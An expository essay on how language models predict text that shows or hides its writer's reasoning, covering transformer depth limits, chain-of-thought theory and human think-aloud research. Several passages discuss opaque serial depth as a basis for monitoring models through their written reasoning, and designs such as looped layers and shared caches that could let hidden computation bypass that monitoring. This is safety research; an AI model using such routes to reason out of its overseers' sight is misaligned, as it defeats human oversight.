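# Written reasoning and hidden deliberation in text, and what each asks of a language model that predicts it

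## How a language model predicts text, and how much it can compute per token

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It learns from a vast amount of writing, most of it by people, who think before or while they write. Some writing shows this thinking, as when a textbook works through the algebra line by line. Other writing gives only the result. The record of a chess game, for example, lists the moves but not the alternatives the players considered and rejected. Predicting one kind of text is a rather different task from predicting the other, and it is not obvious what the second kind requires of the network. That depends on how prediction works and how much computation the network can do between one word and the next.

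### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, it uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) conclude in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for any distribution over texts, including texts by careful planners, there is a next-token predictor that matches it. This result doesn't establish how much computation the predictor needs or whether training finds it.

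Training scores each prediction with a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 = 408", and treat 408 as a single token. A model that has learned only that a three-digit number belongs there, and spreads its probability evenly over all 900 of them, has a loss of log₂ 900, about 9.8 bits. If it also works out that the last digit must be 8, because 7 × 4 is 28, then 90 candidates remain and the loss falls to about 6.5 bits. The loss is 1 bit if the model gives 408 a probability of one half, and zero if it gives 408 a probability of 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, in small steps that lower the average loss. These adjustments reinforce whatever raises the probability of the true token,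 whether that is multiplication, a partial shortcut or a memorized answer.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier text, never from its own guesses. Even if it put most of its probability on 398, the next prediction still starts from "17 × 24 = 408". Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as the implicit standard for models of this type. The network receives a whole passage at once, and a causal mask stops each position from using anything to its right, so a single run produces a prediction at every position. When generating text, the model picks a token, appends it and continues from its own output, so errors can accumulate. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this common complaint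 concerns how a model carries out an answer, not how well it learned to predict each token from correct text.

### Inside a forward pass

One run through the network is called a forward pass. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which can be pictured as a grid with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer. At the bottom, every token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates every vector. First, attention gives each position a weighted mixture of information from its own vector and the vectors at earlier positions, as output by the layer below. Then a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector in the final column to compute the probabilities for the next token.

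Attention lets a later position use results already computed at earlier ones. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a simple example in which a model is given a list of cities beginning with Paris, Washington DC and London, then asked which country the second one is in. The model has probably already looked up the countries in parallel, each at the position of its city's name, so the last position of the question only has to find the second entry and retrieve its country.

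A position in layer 10 can use only what earlier positions had computed by layer 9. What a position computes in the top layer affects only the prediction at that position. Each step in a chain of dependent results therefore moves up at least one layer, so the chain behind any prediction can have no more steps than the model has layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a circuit that a longer input makes wider but never deeper. Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 layers, can do far more computation in parallel when ten thousand tokens precede a prediction than when ten do, but it has 26 sequential rounds of computation in both cases.

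Writing out intermediate results gets around the limit. Suppose the text had read "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so 17 × 24 = 408". When the model predicts 408, it already has 340 and 68 as input tokens, so it can use all its layers for one addition. Without them, the same layers have to compute the partial products and add them, or reach 408 some other way. When generating text, the model produces 340 itself and then takes it as input. Each forward pass can therefore build on the results of earlier ones, which lets a transformer solve problems that no single pass can. In training, the human writer has already supplied the intermediate results. The model still has to predict 340 and 68, but it predicts each from correct preceding text and can use all its layers each time.

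The text a model writes and then reads back carries much less information than the network had when writing it. One test model that Google DeepMind describes has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. A token from that vocabulary can carry at most about 17 bits, so a written step keeps the result it states and loses nearly everything else in the vector.

### Serial depth and opaque serial depth

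The number of computations that have to happen one after another before a result is ready is its serial depth. Counting layers gives a rough idea of it, but "layer" has no fixed meaning, and an attention layer involves more consecutive operations than a plain sum. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, replace the count with a measure from complexity theory. They break the network's computation down into a circuit of elementary gates, each of which either combines two numbers (by adding them, say, or taking the larger) or applies a simple function to one. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network is then

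For a network that computes a function f, Depth(f) is the smallest depth of any circuit that also computes f and whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters.

The size condition shuts out a trick. A gigantic lookup table, with an entry for every possible input, would compute anything at small depth.

Their worked example is a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes two sequential steps, a multiplication and then a simple nonlinear function. The second layer takes four. Each unit multiplies its four inputs by their weights in one step, adds the products in two rounds of pairwise addition, and applies the function. The output takes three steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which brings the network's total depth to nine. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, and such sums account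 for most of the depth in real models.

Informally, opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of computation that does not pass through readable text. The readable points in the computation are the input, the output, and every token of any chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes u from the readable points that feed into it without another readable point in between. Opaque serial depth is the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all readable points. Each new token ends one path and begins another, so the opaque serial depth of an ordinary transformer is the depth of a single forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

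Finding the shallowest circuit that computes what a model computes is intractable, but any circuit that does so gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate such bounds by hand for the Gemma 3 family. At the longest text each model accepts, the bounds run from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The formula for the larger model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds 20. The layers therefore account for most of the bound, and length adds a little through the sums inside attention.

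Twelve thousand consecutive additions and multiplications are not comparable to twelve thousand steps of an argument, and the total also depends on what a single gate is allowed to compute. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values and shorten the circuit further. They get a depth of at most 79 for each layer of Gemma 3 1B, compared with an average of about 173 under the earlier bound. By their count, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years.

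Comparing designs is more informative. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors, T is the number of tokens in the text, and C is the number of unwritten "thoughts". The entry for looped models follows Sheffield and colleagues, and the rest follow Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

| Design | Where an unread path can go | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | L (log T + log D) |
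| Looped transformer, k rounds | Up through the same layers k times | k L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds vectors back instead of tokens | Up, back to the bottom, and up again | C L (log T + log D) |

Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that OpenAI had used the looped design for part of Astra. Responding to the experts' concern, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka adds that reusing layers increases the hidden computation before the next token, just as adding ordinary layers would. Both remarks suggest that looping raises the limit on the length of hidden computation but doesn't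 remove it. One variant would remove it. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) shows that if the rounds of a loop share their stored vectors, an early round at one token can use what a late round computed at the previous token. Chains of computation that bypass the written text can then grow longer as the text does, even though each token still gets a fixed number of rounds.

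The measure also depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated it for a model that produces text by refining a draft over 48 steps. The depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can read what passes between the steps, and 28.6 times if they cannot. Sheffield and colleagues decide such cases by how developers built and trained the model, and under their rule even a garbled chain of thought counts as readable. The difficulty mostly disappears when a model predicts text that people wrote, because the steps on the page are already in ordinary language.

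### Planners on the page and planners in the network

A planner is a writer or program that compares possible actions by their results before choosing one. A chess player who follows two possible captures a few moves ahead and plays the better one is a planner, and so is a route-finding program. An inner optimizer, also called a mesa-optimizer, is a search process that develops inside a model during training and looks for good options. The training procedure is also an optimizer, but it searches over parameter settings before anyone uses the model, whereas an inner optimizer would search over moves, routes or sentences while the model runs.

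A language model can predict text that describes planning without having a planner built into its network. If a player writes "taking the bishop loses the queen, taking the knight wins a pawn, so I take the", the text already contains the comparison, and a model can predict "knight" by following the sentence, without evaluating chess positions. If the text gives only the move, the model has no written comparison to use.

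Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task that isolates the second case. The model receives a scrambled list of the links in a star-shaped graph, where several arms run outward from a central start, and a goal at the tip of one arm. It has to write out the route from start to goal. Under teacher forcing, where the model is given the true earlier steps, every step after the first is trivial because each node on an arm leads to exactly one further node and the model can look up the link. Only the first step needs foresight, because the model has to trace the route back from the goal before it writes anything. With four arms, a model that cannot do this loses 2 bits on the first step's token and almost nothing on the others. They trained both a transformer and Mamba, a different architecture, on the task. Both failed on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on, although the problem is easy.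 The models learned to predict the later steps by looking up links, which left too little training signal to teach them the first step. In some settings, training the model to predict several tokens at once, without the true earlier part of the answer, overcame the failure.

So a network trained on text written with a hidden plan may not learn to plan, even when a planner would fit in the network. For harder problems, a planner may not fit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a classic result that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve planning in general for a standard mathematical model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. They expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. However, the result concerns problems of growing size, and several thousand consecutive operations still leave room for some search. This leaves open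 whether a model must itself plan to predict a planner's text, or can infer the plan from what is already written.

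## How much of the writer's thinking a text shows

Whether a reader can infer a writer's plan depends partly on how much of it is on the page. Differences in how much is shown are easy to measure in Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine a set of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number exactly once. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for which one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

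### One puzzle written four ways

| Kind of text | The puzzle written that way |
|---|---|
| Recorded search | 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves the 30 over. 32 is 8 × 4, so can I make 8 from 25, 30 and 3? 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. That works. |
| Tidied derivation | 30 − 25 = 5. 5 + 3 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32. |
| Bare conclusion | (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 |
| Concealed deliberation | I added 30 and 25 first, which was far too big, so I subtracted them and got 5. Then I saw that 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32. (The student copied the answer from the back of the book.) |

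Recorded search is text that includes the options the writer tried, including the ones they abandoned. A tidied derivation gives the successful steps in order but not how the writer found them, and a bare conclusion gives only the result. Concealed deliberation is text written to hide the writer's real reasons from the reader.

The copying student's text looks just like recorded search. Gandhi and colleagues list four visible marks of searching: dropping a failed approach, checking a result, setting an intermediate target and working backward from the goal. The genuine record in the table has all four, but a careful cheat could fake them all. The classification therefore depends on how the words relate to what the writer actually thought, which a reader can't always check.

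### What each version leaves to guess

Suppose a predictor has learned the rules of the game but cannot search for a solution. If the text gives only the answer, the predictor has to assign the same probability to every legal expression. There are 4! = 24 orders for the four numbers, five ways to place the brackets, and four choices of operation in each of the three gaps, which makes 24 × 5 × 4³ = 7,680 written forms. The predictor's log loss on the answer is therefore log₂ 7,680, or about 12.9 bits.

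Only 16 of those forms equal 32, and all are rearrangements of the same calculation, 4 × (3 + (30 − 25)). A predictor that could find all 16 but had no reason to prefer one would lose 4 bits, so being able to search saves the other 8.9 bits.

A tidied derivation leaves nearly as much to guess. For the first step, the writer picks one of six pairs of numbers and one of six results (a sum, a product, two differences or two quotients), which gives 36 options. The second step, with three numbers left, has 18 options, and the third, with two left, has 6. Multiplying these gives 3,888 derivations, or 11.9 bits. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives 1,152 for games with four numbers, or 10.2 bits, because it allows four operations per pair instead of six.

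The written steps reduce the arithmetic to one easy operation at a time. After "30 − 25 =", a predictor needs only one subtraction to get 5, and the 8 and the 32 are just as easy. The steps don't show why the writer began with 30 − 25, although 31 of the 36 possible first steps can't lead to 32. That first choice takes most of the foresight. There are 3,888 ways to proceed before it and 108 after it, and by the last step, a predictor with 8 and 4 left only has to check which of six results is 32. The planning was also concentrated at the start in Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graph, where the first move required all of it.

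Recorded search also shows how the writer made the choice. Once the text includes "can I make 8 from 25, 30 and 3?", the reader knows why the 4 is unavailable and has 108 two-step routes to consider. Computer programs can produce much fuller records. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes one that shows every dead end in a search for a way to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The program first multiplies 2 by 5, which leaves 3 and 10, and finds that their sum and difference are 13 and 7. It goes back and multiplies 2 by 3, which leaves 5 and 6, and gets 11 and 1. It goes back again, adds 2 and 3, and reaches 5 + 5 = 10.

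Even that record is incomplete. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, the source of the format, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose to write out the current numbers, the target, the checks and each return to an earlier position. They left out how the program scores its options and why it ignores some of them. A predictor would have to infer the scoring rule from the order in which the program tries the options.

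Full records also get long quickly. With five starting numbers, a single search in this format can run to 60,000 tokens. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses six starting numbers and notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method keeps the work from growing extremely fast as more numbers are added. A person writing for other people has good reason to leave most of the search out.

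People asked to record their searches leave gaps too. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people speak their thoughts while playing the Game of 24, a version with four numbers and a fixed target. The researchers prompted anyone who went quiet, but they still had to discard 1,240 of the 6,400 rounds because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. Players mentioned an intermediate target like the 8 above in only 9 percent of the remaining rounds, so the record in the table is tidier than most real ones.

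### Summing over hidden thoughts

When the thinking is missing, the correct prediction is an average over everything the writer might have thought. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat written text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process and call the unseen part Z. In that notation,

p(next token | text) = Σ_z p(z | text) × p(next token | z, text)

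Here z is one possible line of thought behind the text, and the sum runs over all of them. The factor p(z | text) is the probability that the writer had that thought, given the text so far, and p(next token | z, text) is the probability of the next token if the writer had it.

In the puzzle, z is the expression the writer has in mind, and the prediction is for the first number in a bare answer, ignoring brackets. If all 16 correct expressions are equally likely, p(z | text) is 1/16 for each. The other factor is 1 if the expression begins with the number being predicted and 0 otherwise. Eight of the expressions begin with 4, four with 30, four with 3 and none with 25, so the probabilities for the first number are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

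A predictor that cannot search gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. If the writer's answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, both predictors therefore lose 2 bits on the 30. Searching helps only on the rest of the expression, where the predictor that searches loses 2 more bits and the other loses 10.9.

The equation is true for any choice of z because it is the ordinary rule for averaging over something unknown. It gives the right probability but no method for computing it. A predictor that had memorized a list of solved puzzles could arrive at the same number without representing any line of thought.

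### Three reasons a token is hard to predict

Ruan and colleagues, who train models on thoughts inferred in this way, include both knowledge and reasoning in Z. For example, they take Geoffrey Hinton's remark that GPT-4 is "humanity's butterfly" to rest on knowledge of how developers train such models and on a chain of reasoning that leads to the comparison with metamorphosis. The distinction affects what a network has to compute, because a predictor that lacks a fact needs more information, while one that lacks a reasoning step has to work it out.

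Hidden steps are intermediate results that the writer reached but left out of the text. A predictor with enough time could work them out or find another way to predict what follows. Extra time mostly doesn't help if the text depends on a fact the predictor has never encountered. The writer may also choose freely among several continuations, so that even a predictor that knows all the relevant facts and has worked out all the steps can't be sure which one comes next.

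In principle, one could measure hidden steps, missing facts and free choice separately. The hidden steps are measured by how much a predictor's loss falls when it has unlimited time, and the missing facts by how much further it falls when the predictor is also given those facts. The loss that remains is free choice. The bare answer to the puzzle has 8.9 bits of hidden steps, none of missing facts and 4 of free choice. The 4 bits are an upper limit, since most people would avoid a form with a negative number, such as 3 − 25, and a predictor could learn that habit. The split also depends on the predictor, because the product in "17 × 24 = 408" takes hidden steps for a model that has to multiply but is a fact for one that has memorized it.

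Writers' free choices of wording account for a good deal of the loss in ordinary prose. The blog post *Process vs. Product* imagines training on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and compares a model that writes "The capital city of France is Paris" with one that writes that the capital is Rome. The post treats these errors as equally good in training, because each differs from the original by one word. Training does give every token the same weight, but learning reduces the loss from the two errors by different amounts. The loss on "Paris" can fall almost to zero once the model has learned the fact. If one writer in ten adds "city", the average loss at that point can never fall below about 0.47 bits.

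### Five test cases

A published proof is mostly tidied derivation. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that the list lacks. Each step follows easily from the one before, except for the idea of multiplying and adding 1, and the proof doesn't explain where that idea came from. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) cites recordings of people thinking aloud over geometry proofs, who made progress gradually or by trial and error. Published proofs leave out almost all of that process. They also skip steps that the writer expects readers to fill in, and those passages are bare conclusions, so the labels fit passages better than whole documents.

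A rhymed couplet is harder to place:

*The lamp was out, the fire was low,*
*And all the lane lay deep in snow.*

Suppose the poet chose "snow" before writing the second line. That choice then shaped the earlier words "lane" and "deep". After "And all the", a predictor can treat the likely rhymes (snow, slow, glow, go) as values of z and weigh the words that would lead up to each. After "deep in", the last word is nearly certain. Most of the difficulty comes from the poet's freedom to pick another rhyme. But once the poet had picked one, the words leading up to it depended on an intermediate result that the reader could not yet see.

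A bluffer's hidden thinking may not matter for prediction until later in the text. A seller might write, "I have another buyer, who will sign on Friday." A good bluffer and an honest seller write the same sentence, so telling them apart doesn't help to predict it, but it does help to predict the seller's next message. Suppose that 30 percent of sellers who write this are bluffing, and that after Friday 80 percent of the bluffers come back with a lower price, compared with 10 percent of the honest sellers. The probability of a lower price is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 percent. A predictor can get this probability right on average without deciding whether this seller is lying.

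News reports are usually hard to predict mainly because they contain facts that a model can't infer. If a town council approved a new bridge by 7 votes to 4, a model can't work out the 7 by reasoning about the reporter, who didn't deduce it either. The sentence may still hide a small step of reasoning. If an earlier paragraph mentions that all eleven members voted, the 4 follows from the 7 by subtraction.

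The last case is a list of products of two primes, with entries such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer picked two primes and multiplied them, so there was hardly any deliberation to leave out. A predictor that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is much more work than the writer did. If the smaller prime always comes first, there is only one correct continuation, so the right-hand side of the formula gives a probability of 1. If the primes have several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. Reversing the entry to "89 × 97 = 8,633" replaces the factoring with an easy multiplication. So a token can be very hard to predict even though its writer did little thinking, and the predictor may have to do a very different kind of work from the writer's.

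### Reasons composed after the conclusion

People also write down reasons they thought of only after reaching a conclusion. The text then reads like a tidied derivation, but the steps in it did not produce the result. This is concealed deliberation if the writer knows it and wants to mislead, but often the writer believes what the text says.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers asked. In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name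 a detergent, with Tide as the target answer. Across eight such tests, memorizing the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Most of the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible rather than recalling what went on in their minds. As evidence, they found that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. If they are right, such explanations should be easier to predict than the true causes. To predict why someone says they like a detergent, for example, a model can use the reasons people usually give, which it can learn from other text, without reconstructing what happened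 in that writer's head.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their studies. They had chosen the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, and they questioned people afterwards. They did not claim that people could never report their thinking accurately.

Ericsson and Simon based their reply on that timing. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, so someone thinking aloud only has to put it into words. If people are asked some minutes later why they did something, they may find it easier to make up a sensible answer than to recall the real one. Some questions can't be answered from memory at all, such as how a student who saw the word pairs would have answered without them.

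Nisbett and Wilson interpreted an experiment by Norman Maier differently from Ericsson and Simon. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, usually within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, and people who had also seen a useless hint credited that one. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people don't observe their own problem-solving. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described the solution as coming in more than one step did report the hint, while those who didn't report it had experienced the solution as a single step and so had no intermediate steps to remember.

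What people report about their thinking during a task is usually accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite an analysis of a card-sorting experiment in which people stated their rule before placing each card. In all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said it would go. Thinking aloud doesn't seem to distort the thinking much either. Wurgaft and colleagues found that people who thought aloud solved 49 percent of problems, while people who worked silently on the same problems solved 53 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer, but both groups found the same problems hard.

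Think-aloud reports are incomplete. Ericsson and Simon expect well-practised skills to run automatically and leave only their results in memory, and they note that people tend to fall silent when a problem is most demanding. They also cite a study in which people who wrote their ideas censored them more than people who spoke them. Since language models learn mainly from writing, that finding is a reason to expect more gaps in their training text than in think-aloud recordings.

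More recent evidence also counts against a sweeping reading of Nisbett and Wilson. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, then asked how much each feature had mattered. These reports correlated with weights calculated from the choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Earlier work had mostly found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. Observers who saw all the choices and earned money for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the choosers did, so the choosers were probably not just inferring their reasons from their choices.

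These results are compatible with those of the stocking study. The people choosing homes had the relevant features in front of them, and the researchers had told them to notice how they decided, whereas none of the shoppers was thinking about left and right. A written explanation is more likely to be accurate when it concerns something the writer was weighing at the time than when the real influence was something the writer never noticed.

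Whether a writer gives her reasons before or after her choice also affects how easily a model can predict the text. If a shopper writes, "I took the pair on the right because the knit looked finer," the model has to predict the choice before it sees any reason. If she describes the finer knit first, the choice is easy to predict, even though the knit did not influence it.

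## How written steps let a predictor reproduce a planner

If a text gives a full chain of reasons and intermediate results before its conclusion, a model might reach that conclusion while doing only a small part of the thinking in any one forward pass. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has claimed that models copy human steps in roughly this way. Whether they can depends on four premises:

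1. The text contains the writer's steps, including whatever the writer used to get from one to the next.
2. A single forward pass is enough to compute each step from the text before it.
3. The model can also predict which step the writer will take next.
4. Errors don't build up too fast when the model continues from its own output.

The last premise is needed only for reproducing the planner, because the model then has to write every step itself. When it predicts text that already exists, it always has the true earlier steps.

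### A worked case with five books

Suppose five books, A to E, stand on a shelf in that order, and a list of instructions rearranges them. Each instruction has five numbers, giving the old positions of the books that go first, second and so on. The instruction (2, 1, 3, 5, 4) turns ABCDE into BACED. Then (3, 1, 2, 4, 5) turns that into CBAED, and (5, 2, 3, 4, 1) turns that into DBAEC.

If the text gives the order of the books after every instruction, each new letter takes two look-ups. To write the D in DBAEC, a model finds the 5 at the start of the third instruction and copies the fifth letter of CBAED. The same two look-ups work after the thousandth instruction, so a few layers are enough however long the list is. What to write next is also certain, because the instructions come in a fixed order.

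If the text gives only the final order, the model has to combine the instructions inside the network. Any two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one. The first two above, for example, amount to (3, 2, 1, 5, 4). A network could therefore merge neighbouring pairs of instructions in parallel, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions would take three rounds of merging and a thousand would take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of instructions, but the number of layers is fixed.

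In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of several depths on this task, using numbers in place of books. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, the same as guessing among five numbers. With the running order written out, even shallow models learned the task.

Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so Li and colleagues added a control. They trained models to predict the running order at each position of the input, without feeding those predictions back as text. These models did better than models trained only on answers, but on the three tasks that require a long chain of dependent results, they did much worse than models that could read their own steps. Most of the benefit on those tasks therefore came from feeding results back into the network.

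### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The theory behind these results concerns inputs that get longer while the number of layers stays the same. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can take a majority vote among any number of inputs. Adding up a list of numbers is in TC⁰, but most theorists believe that tracking the five books is not, though nobody has proved it. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers that answer without written steps put them inside TC⁰.

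Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on the number of steps relative to n, the length of the input.

| Steps written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need very little memory. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that these few steps help with |
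| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, which includes tracking the books |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues proved a similar result by construction. They take any circuit of simple logic gates and have a transformer write one gate's output per token. Attention retrieves the gate's two inputs, which are already in the text, and a feed-forward network combines them. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore evaluate a circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, however deep the circuit is.

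The theoretical work that deals most directly with planning is *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studies dynamic programming, a method that breaks a decision into subproblems and stores each answer for reuse. One example is finding the fewest edits that turn one word into another, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a letter. The method fills in a table, and for each entry it compares three options and keeps the one with the fewest edits. A planner also compares actions by their results, and here each comparison is one written step. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can write out the whole table and give the right answer, however long the words are.

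The proof assumes that a small network of fixed size can work out which subproblem comes next. This is reasonable for a table with a fixed order of entries. It is a stronger assumption about people, who tend to work on whatever looks most promising, and making it amounts to assuming the third premise.

The other assumptions also limit how much the theorems imply about real models. The positive results prove that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered normalization step, and they let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length. The negative results depend on unproved conjectures and apply only as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out that a model with dozens of layers can track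 the books through twenty instructions without writing out the steps.

### Learning when the steps are visible

A network may be able to carry out a procedure and still fail to learn it from examples. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed how much visible steps help a very simple model, which scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the tokens so far. In a single step, this model can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. But if its training data contains the right intermediate steps, it can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. No efficient method can learn all such functions from inputs and answers alone.

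Malach also tested this by training a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. It did about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained for arithmetic. Someone has to supply the steps, though, and there may have to be a great many of them.

In Malach's proof, the rule for choosing a token can differ at every position, so the number of training examples required grows with the length of the chain. A transformer, however, uses the same parameters at every position. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) includes this constraint and compares training data that shows every step with data that shows only the question and the final answer.

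Let T be the number of steps and d the VC dimension of the set of rules the learner considers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which those rules can assign every possible pattern of yes and no answers, and it roughly determines how many examples an ordinary learning problem requires. Joshi and colleagues showed that the number of examples required grows at most like d log T if the steps are visible, but can grow like d × T if only the answers are. A visible chain of T steps provides T examples of the same rule. If the steps are hidden, the learner has to allow for up to 2ᵀ possible strings of intermediate symbols between the question and the answer.

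Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that if the steps are visible, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the length T, which removed the dependence left in earlier bounds. When only the answers are visible, they proved that nearly any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some set of rules, so hiding the steps sometimes adds few examples and sometimes very many.

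Seeing the steps can reduce computing time much more than it reduces the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that produce each new bit by checking whether a weighted sum of the last d bits passes a threshold. When the steps are visible, finding the weights is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Unless some standard assumptions in cryptography are false, no method can learn these rules in polynomial time from the answers alone, even with enough examples to identify the rule.

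All of these results assume that one fixed rule produces every token exactly from the text so far. However, people leave out thoughts that affect what they write next, and they might put the same argument differently on another day. The theorems therefore apply best to text such as program output and long multiplication, where the first premise is nearly true.

### How fast errors build up

Under the same assumptions, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that learning to produce an entire chain of reasoning correctly takes essentially no more examples than learning to predict a single token, as Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) summarize the result in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*. One might expect longer chains to be harder to learn, because one wrong token can make the whole answer wrong.

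The method behind that proof is far too slow to use, so Altabaa and colleagues found a simpler one for settings with a limited number of tokens. It trains several models on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. Any single model may err somewhere in a long chain, but different models tend to err in different places, so most are usually right at each step. The number of models needed grows very slowly. For a chain of 1,000 tokens and a 1 percent chance that the guarantee fails, 18 models are enough.

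Small transformers can be very reliable in practice when they write out their steps. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer models on four tasks, including arithmetic expressions and systems of equations, with a million examples of each. Models that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect on all four tasks, while models that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60 percent, even with up to five layers. The solution to a system of five equations took roughly 500 tokens. To get an answer of that length entirely right 99 times in 100, a model can make only about one error per 50,000 tokens.

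Flaws in the training text had little effect on accuracy. In one arithmetic experiment, Feng and colleagues removed a step and corrupted a token in 30 percent of the examples, but accuracy stayed above 95 percent. Models trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

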